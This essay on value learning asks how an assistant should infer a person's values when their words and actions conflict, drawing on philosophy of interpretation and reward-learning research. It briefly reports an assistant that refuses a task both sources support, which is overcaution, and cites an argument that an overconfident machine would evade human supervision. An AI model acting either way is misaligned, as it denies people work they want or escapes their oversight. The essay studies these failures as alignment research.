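The best argument for a single objective comes from philosophers who ask what makes it true that someone has beliefs and desires. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from those facts alone what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts settle the mental ones, and isn't proposing a practical method. He suggests that they do so through six principles that people already use to make sense of one another. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterpart of each principle in a joint likelihood.

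| Principle | What it requires | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | The likelihood of his conduct |
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place | The prior |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to | The likelihood of his statements |
| Generativity | Finite and preferably simple rules give his sentences their meanings | A prior that favors simple groundings |
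| Manifestation | Unless he has a reason to deceive, what he would say shows what he believes | A high β for sincere statements |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same in his language as in ours | One set of values behind words and deeds |

Lewis would first fit beliefs and desires to everything a person does, including what they say, and only then work out what their words mean. On this approach, Ruth's statement that lying is wrong is more behavior to explain by her desires, just as her thank-yous are, and she has no separate set of values for her moral judgments to report.

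Lewis's interpreter can revise the grounding, which the choice formula doesn't allow. If Ruth condemns lying and then insincerely praises a scarf, she may be using "lying" to mean only serious deceptions. A joint likelihood treats the meaning of her words as fixed, so it has to treat the mismatch as error.

The two approaches also differ when no interpretation fits well. Multiplying likelihoods still produces a posterior. Lewis allows that every interpretation may violate some principle, and that different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that if the best interpretations tie and conflict, the person's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. If the posterior for "honesty matters more" is 50 percent, then, the question might have no answer in Ruth's case, and more data wouldn't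 help.

The 1983 postscripts also propose interpreting people as members of a kind. A faulty calculator can still have a certain number in its memory, because the same internal state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, if Ruth is in a state of mind that plays the role of valuing honesty in most people, she might value honesty even though the best interpretation of her alone wouldn't include that value. An observer would need evidence about other people to find out.

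### Beliefs and values from preferences alone

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, shows how belief, desire and meaning might all come from one kind of evidence. His interpreter knows only which of two sentences a person would rather have true, without knowing what either sentence means. Davidson adapts a theory by Richard Jeffrey in which the desirability of a sentence depends partly on how likely the person thinks it is. A sentence that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0, because learning it changes nothing. It follows that

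prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s) / des(not s))

Davidson's example compares "there is no nuclear war tomorrow" with "I find a quarter in the street tomorrow". Suppose both have a desirability of 1, but the desirability of the first being false is −99 and that of the second being false is −0.01. The formula then gives the first a probability of 99 percent and the second about 1 percent, which shows how beliefs can be inferred from preferences.

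To use the formula, the interpreter has to recognize the word for "not". Davidson identifies it from the person's preferences, since nobody can prefer both a sentence and its negation to one that is certain to be true. The interpreter then matches other sentences to whatever makes the person more confident of them, such as rain. The interpreter has to assume that the person is fairly consistent and shares many of the interpreter's beliefs and values. Davidson thinks that without this common ground, we would have no basis for saying what anyone believes or wants.

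This common ground may not extend to white lies. Lillehammer argues in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity* that Davidson's argument establishes agreement on only a limited range of basic values, and notes that Davidson himself expected less agreement about fairness and justice. An observer can use charity to conclude that Ruth cares about her friends' feelings and about the truth, but not to conclude which she puts first. An observer who tries to settle that by charity too will attribute their own ranking to her. Lewis accepts that charity relies on the interpreter's opinions, on the grounds that it would be no better to rely on opinions the interpreter doesn't hold.

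Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object that preferences in Jeffrey's theory generally fix only the product of probability and desirability. Suppose Ruth gives "my friend enjoys her birthday" a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, and "it is sunny tomorrow" a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 0.2. With matching changes to her other attitudes, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.66 and desirabilities of 0.67 and 0.18 would produce the same preferences but reverse which event she thinks is more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that other decision theories avoid this only by requiring more consistency than real people have, or by using information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

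Even if the method worked, moral judgments wouldn't directly reveal preferences. Davidson finds it hard to see how wanting something and judging it desirable could be entirely separate. But he also says that judging an act good differs from judging that one ought to do it, and that there is no simple connection between preferences and moral judgments. Ruth's mind can therefore be coherent even if no single weight on honesty explains both her choices and her moral judgments.

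### What a moral verdict is about

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) apply distinctions from moral philosophy to reinforcement learning in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They treat morality and self-interest as separate domains, so an act can be right by one standard and wrong by the other. Ruth's verdict may concern only morality, while her thank-you reflects everything she cares about, including a pleasant evening.

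They also distinguish a reason for or against an act from an overall judgment of it. Suppose you promised to have dinner with a friend but missed it to save a drowning child. You did the right thing, but your promise was still a reason to go, which may be why you feel you should apologize. When Ruth says "I lied, and lying is wrong," she may be giving one reason against what she did while still thinking it was best overall. If so, an observer who records her statement as an overall judgment will wrongly infer that she acted against her own judgment.

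Ranking acts is also different from forbidding some of them, as the example of Daniel's birthday present showed. On the standard account that Knoks and Slavkovik follow, goodness comes in degrees and some things are neither good nor bad, but an act is either right or wrong.

### Whether a moral judgment has to motivate

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Internalists hold that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected, while externalists hold that the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to do what is right, which a person might lack.

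R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people who sincerely accept that they ought to do something will do it if they can, which is a strict form of internalism. Michael Smith defended a weaker form in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that people who judge an act right are motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational, for example because of weakness of will. Externalists such as David Brink reply that an amoralist could know what morality requires and not care.

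This dispute affects what an observer should infer from Ruth's lies. Suppose the observer starts out 80 percent sure that she sincerely thinks white lies are wrong. If she doesn't think so, she lies on 80 percent of birthdays. If she does and the judgment motivates her, she lies on half of them. Her choice on each birthday is independent of the others. For the last two rows of the table, suppose also that, if she holds the judgment, there is a 50 percent chance that it doesn't motivate her at all, in which case she still lies on 80 percent of birthdays.

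| View | Probability that she is sincere after one lie | After six lies in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere judgment always prevails if she is able to act on it | 0 | 0 |
| Sincere judgment always provides some motivation | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Sincere judgment may leave her unmoved because she doesn't care about doing right | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Sincere judgment may leave her unmoved because she is irrational | 0.76 | 0.68 |

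The last two rows agree because they predict the same behavior. If Ruth is sincere, both make it about 94 percent likely after six lies that her judgment isn't moving her. But an externalist can conclude that she doesn't care much about doing right, which makes her conduct a fair guide to what she wants. Smith would say that her practical reasoning has failed, which makes her conduct a poor guide.

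Data can help answer a related question, whether Ruth's conduct changes when her judgment does. Smith argued that a good person's motivation reliably follows a change in moral opinion, and that externalists could explain this only by attributing to such people a general desire to do whatever is right. He thought a good person instead cares directly about friends and honesty. Externalists can answer that people may have both kinds of concern. If Ruth told the truth more often after becoming stricter about lying, that would be better evidence of a link between her judgment and her conduct than any single comparison of her acts and verdicts, although something else might have changed both.

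### What one utility function leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to representing a person's values by a utility function, which, like a reward function, gives each option a number. They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people. If we know only that Ruth prefers one reply to another, we don't know whether she thinks the rejected reply is cruel, cowardly or merely awkward.

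They also argue that some values may be impossible to measure on a common scale. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose Ruth can't decide whether a frank answer or a kind lie is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better-worded frank answer should win. If she still can't decide, and this isn't just ignorance of her own preferences, no pair of numbers can describe how she compares them. The choice formula would treat her hesitation as a near tie or a low β.

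Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on arguments that rational people needn't maximize expected utility. They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. An assistant that drafts Ruth's letters might follow the standards of a good secretary, and so write what she asks for without needing to know whether she values honesty more than ease. This makes inferring her values less urgent, but people still have to negotiate the standards, and they too may say one thing and do another.

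De Font-Reaulx keeps a single system of values but adds the reasons behind them. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The sum covers every other outcome x that o affects. In the simple version of the formula, each impact is the value of x minus the value of its absence, multiplied by how much o raises or lowers the probability of x.

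Suppose Ruth values an honest answer at 1 for its own sake. She thinks honesty would lower her friend's chance of enjoying the evening from 90 to 40 percent. She values that enjoyment at 3, so the impact is −1.5. She also thinks honesty would raise the chance of lasting trust, which she values at 2, from 70 to 80 percent, for an impact of 0.2. Adding both impacts to the 1 gives −0.3, so she tends to lie. If her verdict reflects the 1 and her conduct reflects the −0.3, both are accurate.

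This may be the best way to keep a single objective, because Ruth's words and deeds draw on different parts of the same system. It also makes a testable prediction. If Ruth learned that honesty would lower her friend's chance of enjoying the evening only to 70 percent, the total would become 0.6, and she should become more honest without changing what she values for its own sake. But the observer has to assume that her verdict concerns r(o), when it might concern V(o) or something else. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether an AI system should serve what people want given their false beliefs, or what they would want if they knew better.

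### Two linked reward functions

An observer who doubts that acts and verdicts share an objective can give each its own. Let m be how much better the honest option is by Ruth's moral standards, and w how much more she wants it overall. With β at 1 for both,

log-odds of a verdict for honesty = m

log-odds of an honest act = w

The model links them through a correlation, ρ. If both numbers average zero and have the same spread across topics, and they are linearly related, the best estimate of w from m alone is ρ × m. If ρ is 1, the model reduces to the single reward function, and if ρ is 0, her verdicts don't help predict her conduct.

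The link is most useful when one source is missing. Suppose Ruth has never had to answer the friend with dementia, but her verdicts favor the comforting lie with log-odds of 2, so m is −2. At the best estimate of w, she would tell the lie 88 percent of the time if ρ is 1, 77 percent if it is 0.6, and 50 percent if it is 0.

The observer can't learn ρ from the scarves alone, because one pair of numbers is compatible with almost any correlation. Estimating ρ would take data on many topics or many people, and even then an average could mislead. If Ruth follows her verdicts about money but ignores them about presents, a moderate overall correlation would be too low for money and too high for presents.

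Separate reward functions let the observer predict Ruth's acts and verdicts without calling either a mistake, but they don't determine which function an assistant should serve. Suppose it maximizes λm + (1 − λ)w, where λ is the weight on her moral standards (m) relative to her wants (w). If m is 2.2 and w is −1.1, as her verdicts and lies suggested earlier, it should write an honest note whenever λ is above one third. λ is 1 if verdicts take priority and 0 if conduct does. The assistant can't infer λ from her behavior, and the one-third threshold holds only if a unit of moral reward is worth the same as a unit of wanting.

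### Values with constraints

The observer could also keep one reward function for what Ruth wants and add a list of acts she considers forbidden. If she always obeyed the list, the choice formula would apply only to permitted acts, and every forbidden act would have zero probability. Her first lie would then prove that she has no constraint against lying. To allow for lapses, the observer can instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of each forbidden act, but the result is just another reward function.

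A penalty and a constraint lead to different choices when the stakes rise. Suppose a lie carries a penalty of 3, and pleasing each friend is worth 1. Ruth should then lie if it would please more than three friends, whereas a constraint rules out the lie however many it would please. A penalty can also favor telling one lie today to avoid telling two tomorrow, but a strict constraint still forbids today's lie. Few people face many such choices, so most of the evidence about constraints would have to come from verdicts.

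Knoks and Slavkovik examine three ways of building morality into a reinforcement learning system. Abel and colleagues use a single moral reward function that the system is unsure of and can ask about. This gives "moral" a clear meaning but doesn't guarantee that the morality the system learns is sensible. In their deliberately strange example, the system doesn't know whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them, and it will kill them if that is the answer it gets.

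Noothigattu and colleagues teach a system to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. They learn one policy from demonstrations of the desired behavior and another from the game's rewards, then train the system to switch between them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the demonstrations mix the moral rule with ordinary play, so neither policy represents morality alone. Ruth's conduct poses the same problem, because even her honest acts may come partly from wanting a quiet life.

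Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each value its own reward function and rank the values in a fixed order, so the system does as well as it can on the first before considering the next. This keeps different moral reasons separate, but it also gives them the same order of importance in every situation. If honesty ranks above kindness, the smallest gain in honesty justifies any amount of distress, and the friend with dementia has to hear about her husband's death every time she asks. Ranking kindness first would let Ruth lie to spare a friend the slightest disappointment.

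### Asking three questions separately

An observer can also ask each question separately instead of treating answers to different questions as evidence of one objective. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports such a test on six language models released in 2024 and 2025. Each prompt describes someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The prompts vary in the seriousness of the crime, and each asks whether it is right to report it, whether people do report it, or whether "you" report it. The 1,296 prompts are divided equally among the three questions.

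On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90 percent of the time and that they would report about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. They predicted less reporting when the offender was closer to the witness and more when the crime was more serious. For example, when a best friend committed a serious burglary, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people wouldn't do it. The models used more words associated with loyalty when explaining their predictions of what people do.

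No single reward function with positive coefficients can explain both answers in such a case, just as none can explain both Ruth's acts and her verdicts. A reward function inferred from the pooled answers would describe neither the models' moral judgments nor their predictions.

The results are weaker evidence about real conduct. The models gave their verdicts, predictions and decisions only in words, with no friendship at stake. To check the predictions, the researchers had four people mark which of 80 cases should be reported, so they compared predictions of conduct with human verdicts instead of human behavior. The close match between verdicts and decisions also depended on the model. In a further test on versions of the open model OLMo, one version called reporting right 84 percent of the time but chose to report 53 percent of the time. It predicted that people would report 11 percent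 of the time.

The question about rightness was also ambiguous, because "right" can mean permitted or required. A woman who would never report her brother might say that reporting him is right, meaning only that it is permitted, and think that keeping quiet is permitted too. Her answer would then be consistent with her silence, but an observer could learn this only by also asking her whether it would be wrong not to report him.

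## Acting and asking while the sources disagree

An assistant may have to act before anyone has settled what a person's actions and judgments show about their values. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language will infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, and one that learns from choices will infer just as confidently that she prefers cake. Perhaps she only talks about toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that she has one true reward function, so at least one method must be wrong, but they don't try to say which. They want an assistant that admits its uncertainty and is still useful to her.

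### An answer that neither source supports

Multiplying the likelihoods can make an observer more certain even when the sources disagree. Let x be how much more Alice values toast than cake. Suppose her words suggest that x is about 4 and her meals suggest that it is about −4, with each likelihood a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The product of the two curves peaks at 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.71. The observer is now more certain than either source alone would justify, and concludes that Alice hardly cares which she eats. Yet under each source, 0 is about 3,000 times less likely than that source's best estimate.

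When one of the models is wrong, every candidate reward function fits at least one source badly. Bayes' rule then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which hides how badly the candidates fitted.

Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces this kind of false compromise to the thin tails of the normal curve, which make large errors extremely unlikely. A curve with heavier tails allows for a source being far off. If both of Alice's curves were Student distributions with 4 degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice, their product would have two peaks, near −3.5 and 3.5, each about three times as high as the middle. But Gagnon aims to discard prior information that conflicts with data he assumes are trustworthy, and Alice's assistant doesn't know which source to trust.

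A simpler remedy assigns each source some probability of being irrelevant. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes this for analyses that draw on older data. Statisticians mix the distribution implied by the older data with a vague one, and the weight on the vague one, w, is the probability that the older data don't apply.

Ruth's sixty lies and twenty truths, weighed against three verdicts, made it practically impossible that honesty matters more to her. If the observer sets w at 10 percent for each source, the probability that it does is 34 percent. If they double w to 20 percent for her conduct alone, the probability rises to 52 percent. The result now depends on the observer's doubts about each source rather than on the amount of data, and the data can't determine those doubts.

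### What a combined belief should allow for

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from how the assistant will use its belief about the reward. It has to act, learn more about the reward and avoid closing off options that Alice may turn out to want. It also has to act before it has finished learning. A household robot, for example, should be able to bake a cake without first finding out how its owner wants the walls painted. From these uses they derive four requirements for the belief, for the case where reward functions are weighted sums of features such as cost and time.

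The belief should include reward functions that mix the two sources, since each source may have some weights right and others wrong. For example, the true reward function might have the weight on cost implied by Alice's words and the weight on comfort implied by her behavior.

The belief should also include trade-offs between the two that the sources suggest. Suppose Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. She says she wants the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones. Suppose her words imply that an hour is nine times as bad as a dollar, which favors the $9 flight, while her bookings imply that a dollar is nine times as bad as an hour, which favors the $1 flight. If she actually minds an hour and a dollar equally, the $2 flight is best, and if she minds an hour twice as much as a dollar, the $6 flight is best. An assistant that considered only the two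 extremes would not ask about the trade-offs that make the $2 or $6 flight best.

The remaining requirements concern behavior. When both sources lead to the same behavior, the belief should mostly lead to it too. If Alice's words and habits both favor washing dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't keep asking her about soap. When the sources lead to different behaviors, the belief should give both behaviors similar weight, so that one source doesn't dominate merely because its rewards are more numerous.

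No method they tested fully meets all four. The more an assistant trusts what both sources agree on, the less it can recover if the sources share a mistake.

### Mixing behavior instead of rewards

Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds on the inverse reward design that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for Alice the engineer and her lava. It assumes that each input reward function produces sensible behavior for some task in a familiar setting, and it mixes that behavior. For the Alice who eats cake, it works like this:

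1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of meals. For each one, plan with the toast reward function with probability b and with the cake reward function otherwise.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole batch as the work of one noisily rational person.
4. Keep that reward function, draw a new b and repeat.

If b is 0.7 and seven of ten simulated meals are toast, fitting the choice formula with β at 1 gives toast a reward 0.85 higher than cake. If the next b is 0.1 and one meal in ten is toast, the fitted reward for cake is 2.2 higher than for toast. After many rounds, the collection of fitted reward functions serves as the assistant's belief.

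Every reward function in the collection leads to behavior whose average features lie between those of the two inputs. This gives MIRD its guarantee. If following Alice's words would really earn 8 and following her habits would earn 3, then an assistant that follows any one of these reward functions will earn between 3 and 8 on average, so it can't do worse than the worse input. (The proof assumes that the assistant plans with the same degree of noise that the method used when fitting.)

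Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound of its kind, but it helps little if both inputs are wrong. Suppose Alice has an undiagnosed wheat allergy, so that toast is really worth −5 and cake −8. The bound guarantees only that she will do no worse than −8, even though a salad might have been worth 6.

Averaging the rewards themselves lacks even this guarantee, because it can favor an act that neither source favors. Suppose Ruth's verdicts imply a reward of 1 for telling her friend the truth and 0 for lying, and her conduct implies the reverse. She could also make Daniel break the news. Her friend would learn the truth and Ruth would have a pleasant evening, so each reward function gives this option 0.8. Its average is 0.8, while telling the truth herself and lying each average 0.5. Following either source alone would leave Daniel out, and so would MIRD, because he appears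 in none of the behavior it mixes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure to show that adding or averaging rewards can discard something both sources agree on.

### Making dough and stopping

To test the methods, they built a small simulated kitchen with jars of flour. The assistant can turn flour into dough or directly into pasta, and it can turn dough into cake or toast. It can't undo any of these steps.

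The assistant plans with a version of attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects. At each step it takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) − λ · E[max(Qᵣ(nothing) − Qᵣ(a), 0)]

Q(a) is the long-run reward the assistant expects after the action. Qᵣ is the same quantity under one candidate reward function r, and E averages over the candidates. The second term is therefore the value the action would put out of reach, compared with doing nothing, and λ sets its weight.

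If half the candidates favor cake and half favor toast, making dough loses no value under either half. Turning the dough into cake would achieve nothing under the candidates that favor toast, and the only benefit would be having the cake one step sooner. So the assistant makes dough and stops, which gives it time to ask Alice.

Earlier versions put the penalty into the reward, which discourages any plan that ends in a large change. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply it only when choosing an action, so the assistant can start on such a plan and pause before the step that can't be undone. Rewarding reversibility alone wouldn't work here. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) found that it fails when the task itself needs irreversible steps, and proposed rewarding the ability to carry out possible future tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found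 that preserving the ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. That is a simple way to avoid breaking equipment, but a random goal might have nothing to do with toast.

The table shows what the assistant did with six ways of combining the rewards. In the first test, one source gave 3 to cake, the other gave 3 to toast, and both gave 1 to pasta. In the second, both favored cake.

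| Method | How it combines the two reward functions | Cake against toast | Both favor cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Sums them into one | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | Puts a normal curve around their average | Keeps the flour | Doesn't make cake |
| Random averages | Averages them with many different weights | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| Uniform points | Takes each food's number from either source, with all combinations equally likely | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
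| MIRD | Mixes the behavior they lead to | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Mixes the behavior that all the uniform-points combinations lead to | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

In the first test, whether dough or flour is the better result depends on how far the observer trusts the sources. If either Alice's words or her habits are right, she wants toast or cake, respectively, and dough is useful progress. If both are wrong, she may want pasta, and making dough has used up the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the test both ways, and the methods that succeed on one scoring fail on the other.

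The Gaussian method fails the second test because it makes the assistant too cautious. Its estimate for cake is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22 percent chance that Alice dislikes cake. The assistant therefore refuses to bake one, even though both sources support doing so.

In a further test, one source gave a reward of 1 for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. Adding the rewards always produced toast. MIRD and its variant produced toast least often, though they sometimes did nothing because the fitted reward functions occasionally gave dough a negative value. The tests all used a small grid, mostly with hand-written rewards and no human participants, and none let the assistant ask a question.

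### When the middle course is wrong

Making dough works because it is a step toward both meals. Ruth's assistant can do something similar by drafting "How lovely that you remembered!" and leaving the line about the scarf for her to write. Many moral choices, however, have no first step that suits both options.

Suppose Ruth has promised to drive a friend to a hospital 40 miles away. She judges it right to go, though she habitually stays at home. Driving 20 miles and turning back would waste her afternoon and leave her friend without treatment. Telling her friend in advance that she won't drive would be better, since the friend could find another driver.

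MIRD could recommend this half-journey if the observer chose the features badly. Mixing the two kinds of behavior equally gives an average of 20 miles. If miles driven is the only feature, a reward function that makes every distance equally good fits that average, and an assistant that follows it may well turn back halfway. The guarantee doesn't help, because it assumes that the true reward depends only on the listed features, and here it depends on arrival, which isn't listed. Adding arrival as a feature solves the problem, because if half the trips arrive and the average is still 20 miles, the other trips must cover no distance.

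Ruth would then keep half her promises in full, but her friends could never rely on her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to laws that split a moral dispute in a similar way, by treating like cases differently on arbitrary grounds. He called them checkerboard statutes and thought they lacked integrity. Westmoreland disputes that integrity is the only ground for condemning such laws, so people who reject Dworkin's theory may still object if Ruth chooses arbitrarily when to be truthful.

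Some compromises are good, such as telling her friend gently the next morning. But the assistant needs evidence about the compromise itself to know whether Ruth would accept it.

Waiting can also be a choice. When the armed men ask Huck who is on his raft, silence would probably give Jim away. The penalty for lost options compares each act with doing nothing, so it does not protect an option that will disappear if the assistant does nothing.

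### Choosing a question

If there is time, the assistant can ask. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unsure the assistant is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate reward functions. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the assistant can't predict.

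Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Ruth puts honesty first or ease first, and considers three questions.

| Question | Chance of "yes" if honesty comes first | Chance of "yes" if ease comes first | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the note tell her the truth about the scarf? | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Is this lie better than that nearly identical lie? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Should the note thank her for remembering? | 98% | 98% | 0 |

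An older rule, volume removal, scores the second question at least as highly as the first, because its score depends only on how evenly the answers are expected to split. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options is optimal under that rule. They also describe a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. The question divides the possible speeds in half, but nobody could answer it. In their simulations, questions chosen by information gain were easier to answer and led to faster learning.

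The rule also determines when to stop asking. If Ruth says yes, a second, equally informative question would gain 0.21 bits, and if she says yes again, a third would gain only 0.03. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question and stop when no question would gain more than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the assistant would ask twice.

But bits don't measure how much is at stake. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's clarifying questions using expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting on what they know now. If there is a 27 percent chance that honesty matters more to Ruth, and a wrongly tactful note would mean a loss of 10, sending it has an expected regret of 2.7. A perfectly reliable answer would be worth up to that much trouble. In the experiments, people asked more when they were less certain, especially when covering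 every possibility in one reply was burdensome.

Jeon and colleagues also use information gain to choose between kinds of feedback. In their grid simulations, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on β.

Choosing questions carefully may gain little when the questions are moral. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences changed during questioning, varied at random or followed a different kind of rule from the one the learner assumed. With few features, one selection method recovered quickly after a change. With many features and a drastic change, selected questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the method had chosen them using answers that no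 longer applied. Selection also lost its advantage when the assumed rule was badly wrong, a realistic worry with someone whose acts and verdicts conflict.

### An answer is another verdict

The gain of 0.53 bits assumed that Ruth would answer according to her values, but whether she does is part of the dispute. If she values ease and talks to please, she might still say yes 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if she values honesty. The question would then yield 0.004 bits. The assistant can't use the formula to choose between 0.53 and 0.004, because it has to assume how Ruth answers before it can calculate either figure.

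Asking Ruth questions in words adds evidence only about her verdicts. Two more answers like the ones she has already given would raise the probability that honesty matters more to her from the original 27 percent to 73 percent, so an assistant could reverse its conclusion just by asking again. Asking her to write a real note herself would instead add evidence about her conduct. The information-gain rule doesn't correct for this. A source with a higher β usually looks more informative, so the assistant will tend to go back to whichever source it already trusts.

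Questions might also change what people do. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and reported that asking people what they intended or expected to do shifted their behavior by 0.24 standard deviations, and by more when the behavior was socially desirable. If that held for Ruth, asking whether she means to be honest would make her a little more honest.

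Later evidence is weaker. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of 0.06 across 43 randomized trials. In the six trials whose plans the researchers had registered in advance, it was −0.02, which is no clear effect. The trials concerned behaviors like vaccination and flossing. In a moral conflict, what a question brings to Ruth's attention may matter more than being asked.

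### Questions about the conflict itself

The most direct approach is to name the conflict. The assistant might say, "You've told me that kind lies are wrong, and you've praised her last six scarves. Which should this note follow?" Nielsen and Rehbeck similarly confronted people with their own inconsistencies. Her answer is still a verdict, but in giving it she endorses a way to resolve this particular conflict. If the assistant quotes her principle, it should also mention her friend's feelings.

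Ruth should be able to answer "I can't rank them," because recording that she can't decide is better than forcing an answer and treating it as a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers someone with two competing utility functions who has to choose anyway. It models her as drawing a new weight for each utility every time, so her answers vary and look like mistakes. A machine that treats them as mistakes and has no uncertainty about what she wants will always evade her supervision. When people's preferences varied like this in Keswani and colleagues' simulations, selecting questions helped only if the variation was small.

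Changing how unpleasant honesty is for Ruth can help separate the explanations for her lies. At a party, the truth hurts her friend and embarrasses Ruth, so her lies don't show which she is avoiding. The assistant could offer to send an honest note that her friend will read while Ruth is away. This removes most of Ruth's embarrassment but not her friend's disappointment. If Ruth accepts, embarrassment was probably behind many of the lies. If she refuses, she may be protecting her friend, or she may not value honesty as much as she says. A real offer is better than an imaginary one because accepting it has consequences. If the offer has to be imaginary, the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues suggests describing the occasion in detail.

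Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe experiments that vary two costs like this for both acts and verdicts. Participants first choose between options that pay them more and options that give someone fewer electric shocks. The value of the more harmful option is

V = (1 − κ) · extra money − κ · extra shocks

where κ measures how averse the person is to causing harm. Someone with a κ of 0.2 accepts the harmful option when the extra money is more than a quarter of the extra shocks, in the units of the experiment. Participants then judge how blameworthy another person's choices are in the same task. The money and the shocks vary independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one matters to blame. Blame rose with the pain and fell with the profit, so the same two considerations pulled in opposite directions in verdicts as in conduct. A version for Ruth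 would vary her embarrassment and her friend's disappointment separately, and ask her both to choose and to judge.

The experiment also suggests asking about someone else in the same position. *Perceived impact of information signals on opinions about gluten-free diets* asks about a hypothetical other person because people feel less pressure to make someone else look good. The pressure can be considerable. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* cites a study from early in the Covid-19 pandemic in which 94.5 percent of people said, when asked directly, that they washed their hands properly. The figure was 78.1 percent with a different kind of indirect question, which conceals each person's answer. But that technique only estimates a rate for a group, so it can't show whether Ruth is telling the truth.

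*Is what's unexpected undesirable?* warns that asking a person how others see something may measure the person's beliefs about society instead of their own opinion. For example, someone who admires assertive women but thinks society is too hard on them might report that society dislikes assertiveness. It is therefore better to ask Ruth "What should Daniel write?" than "What would most people write?"

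Even then, Ruth's answer may not apply to herself. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* notes that people are often stricter with others. If Ruth says Daniel should tell his friend the truth but her own note should contain a lie, she may be making an exception for herself, or she may think her friend is easier to hurt than his. The assistant can check by asking what Daniel should write if the scarf had come from her friend. If she now says he should lie too, her answers differed because of the friend.
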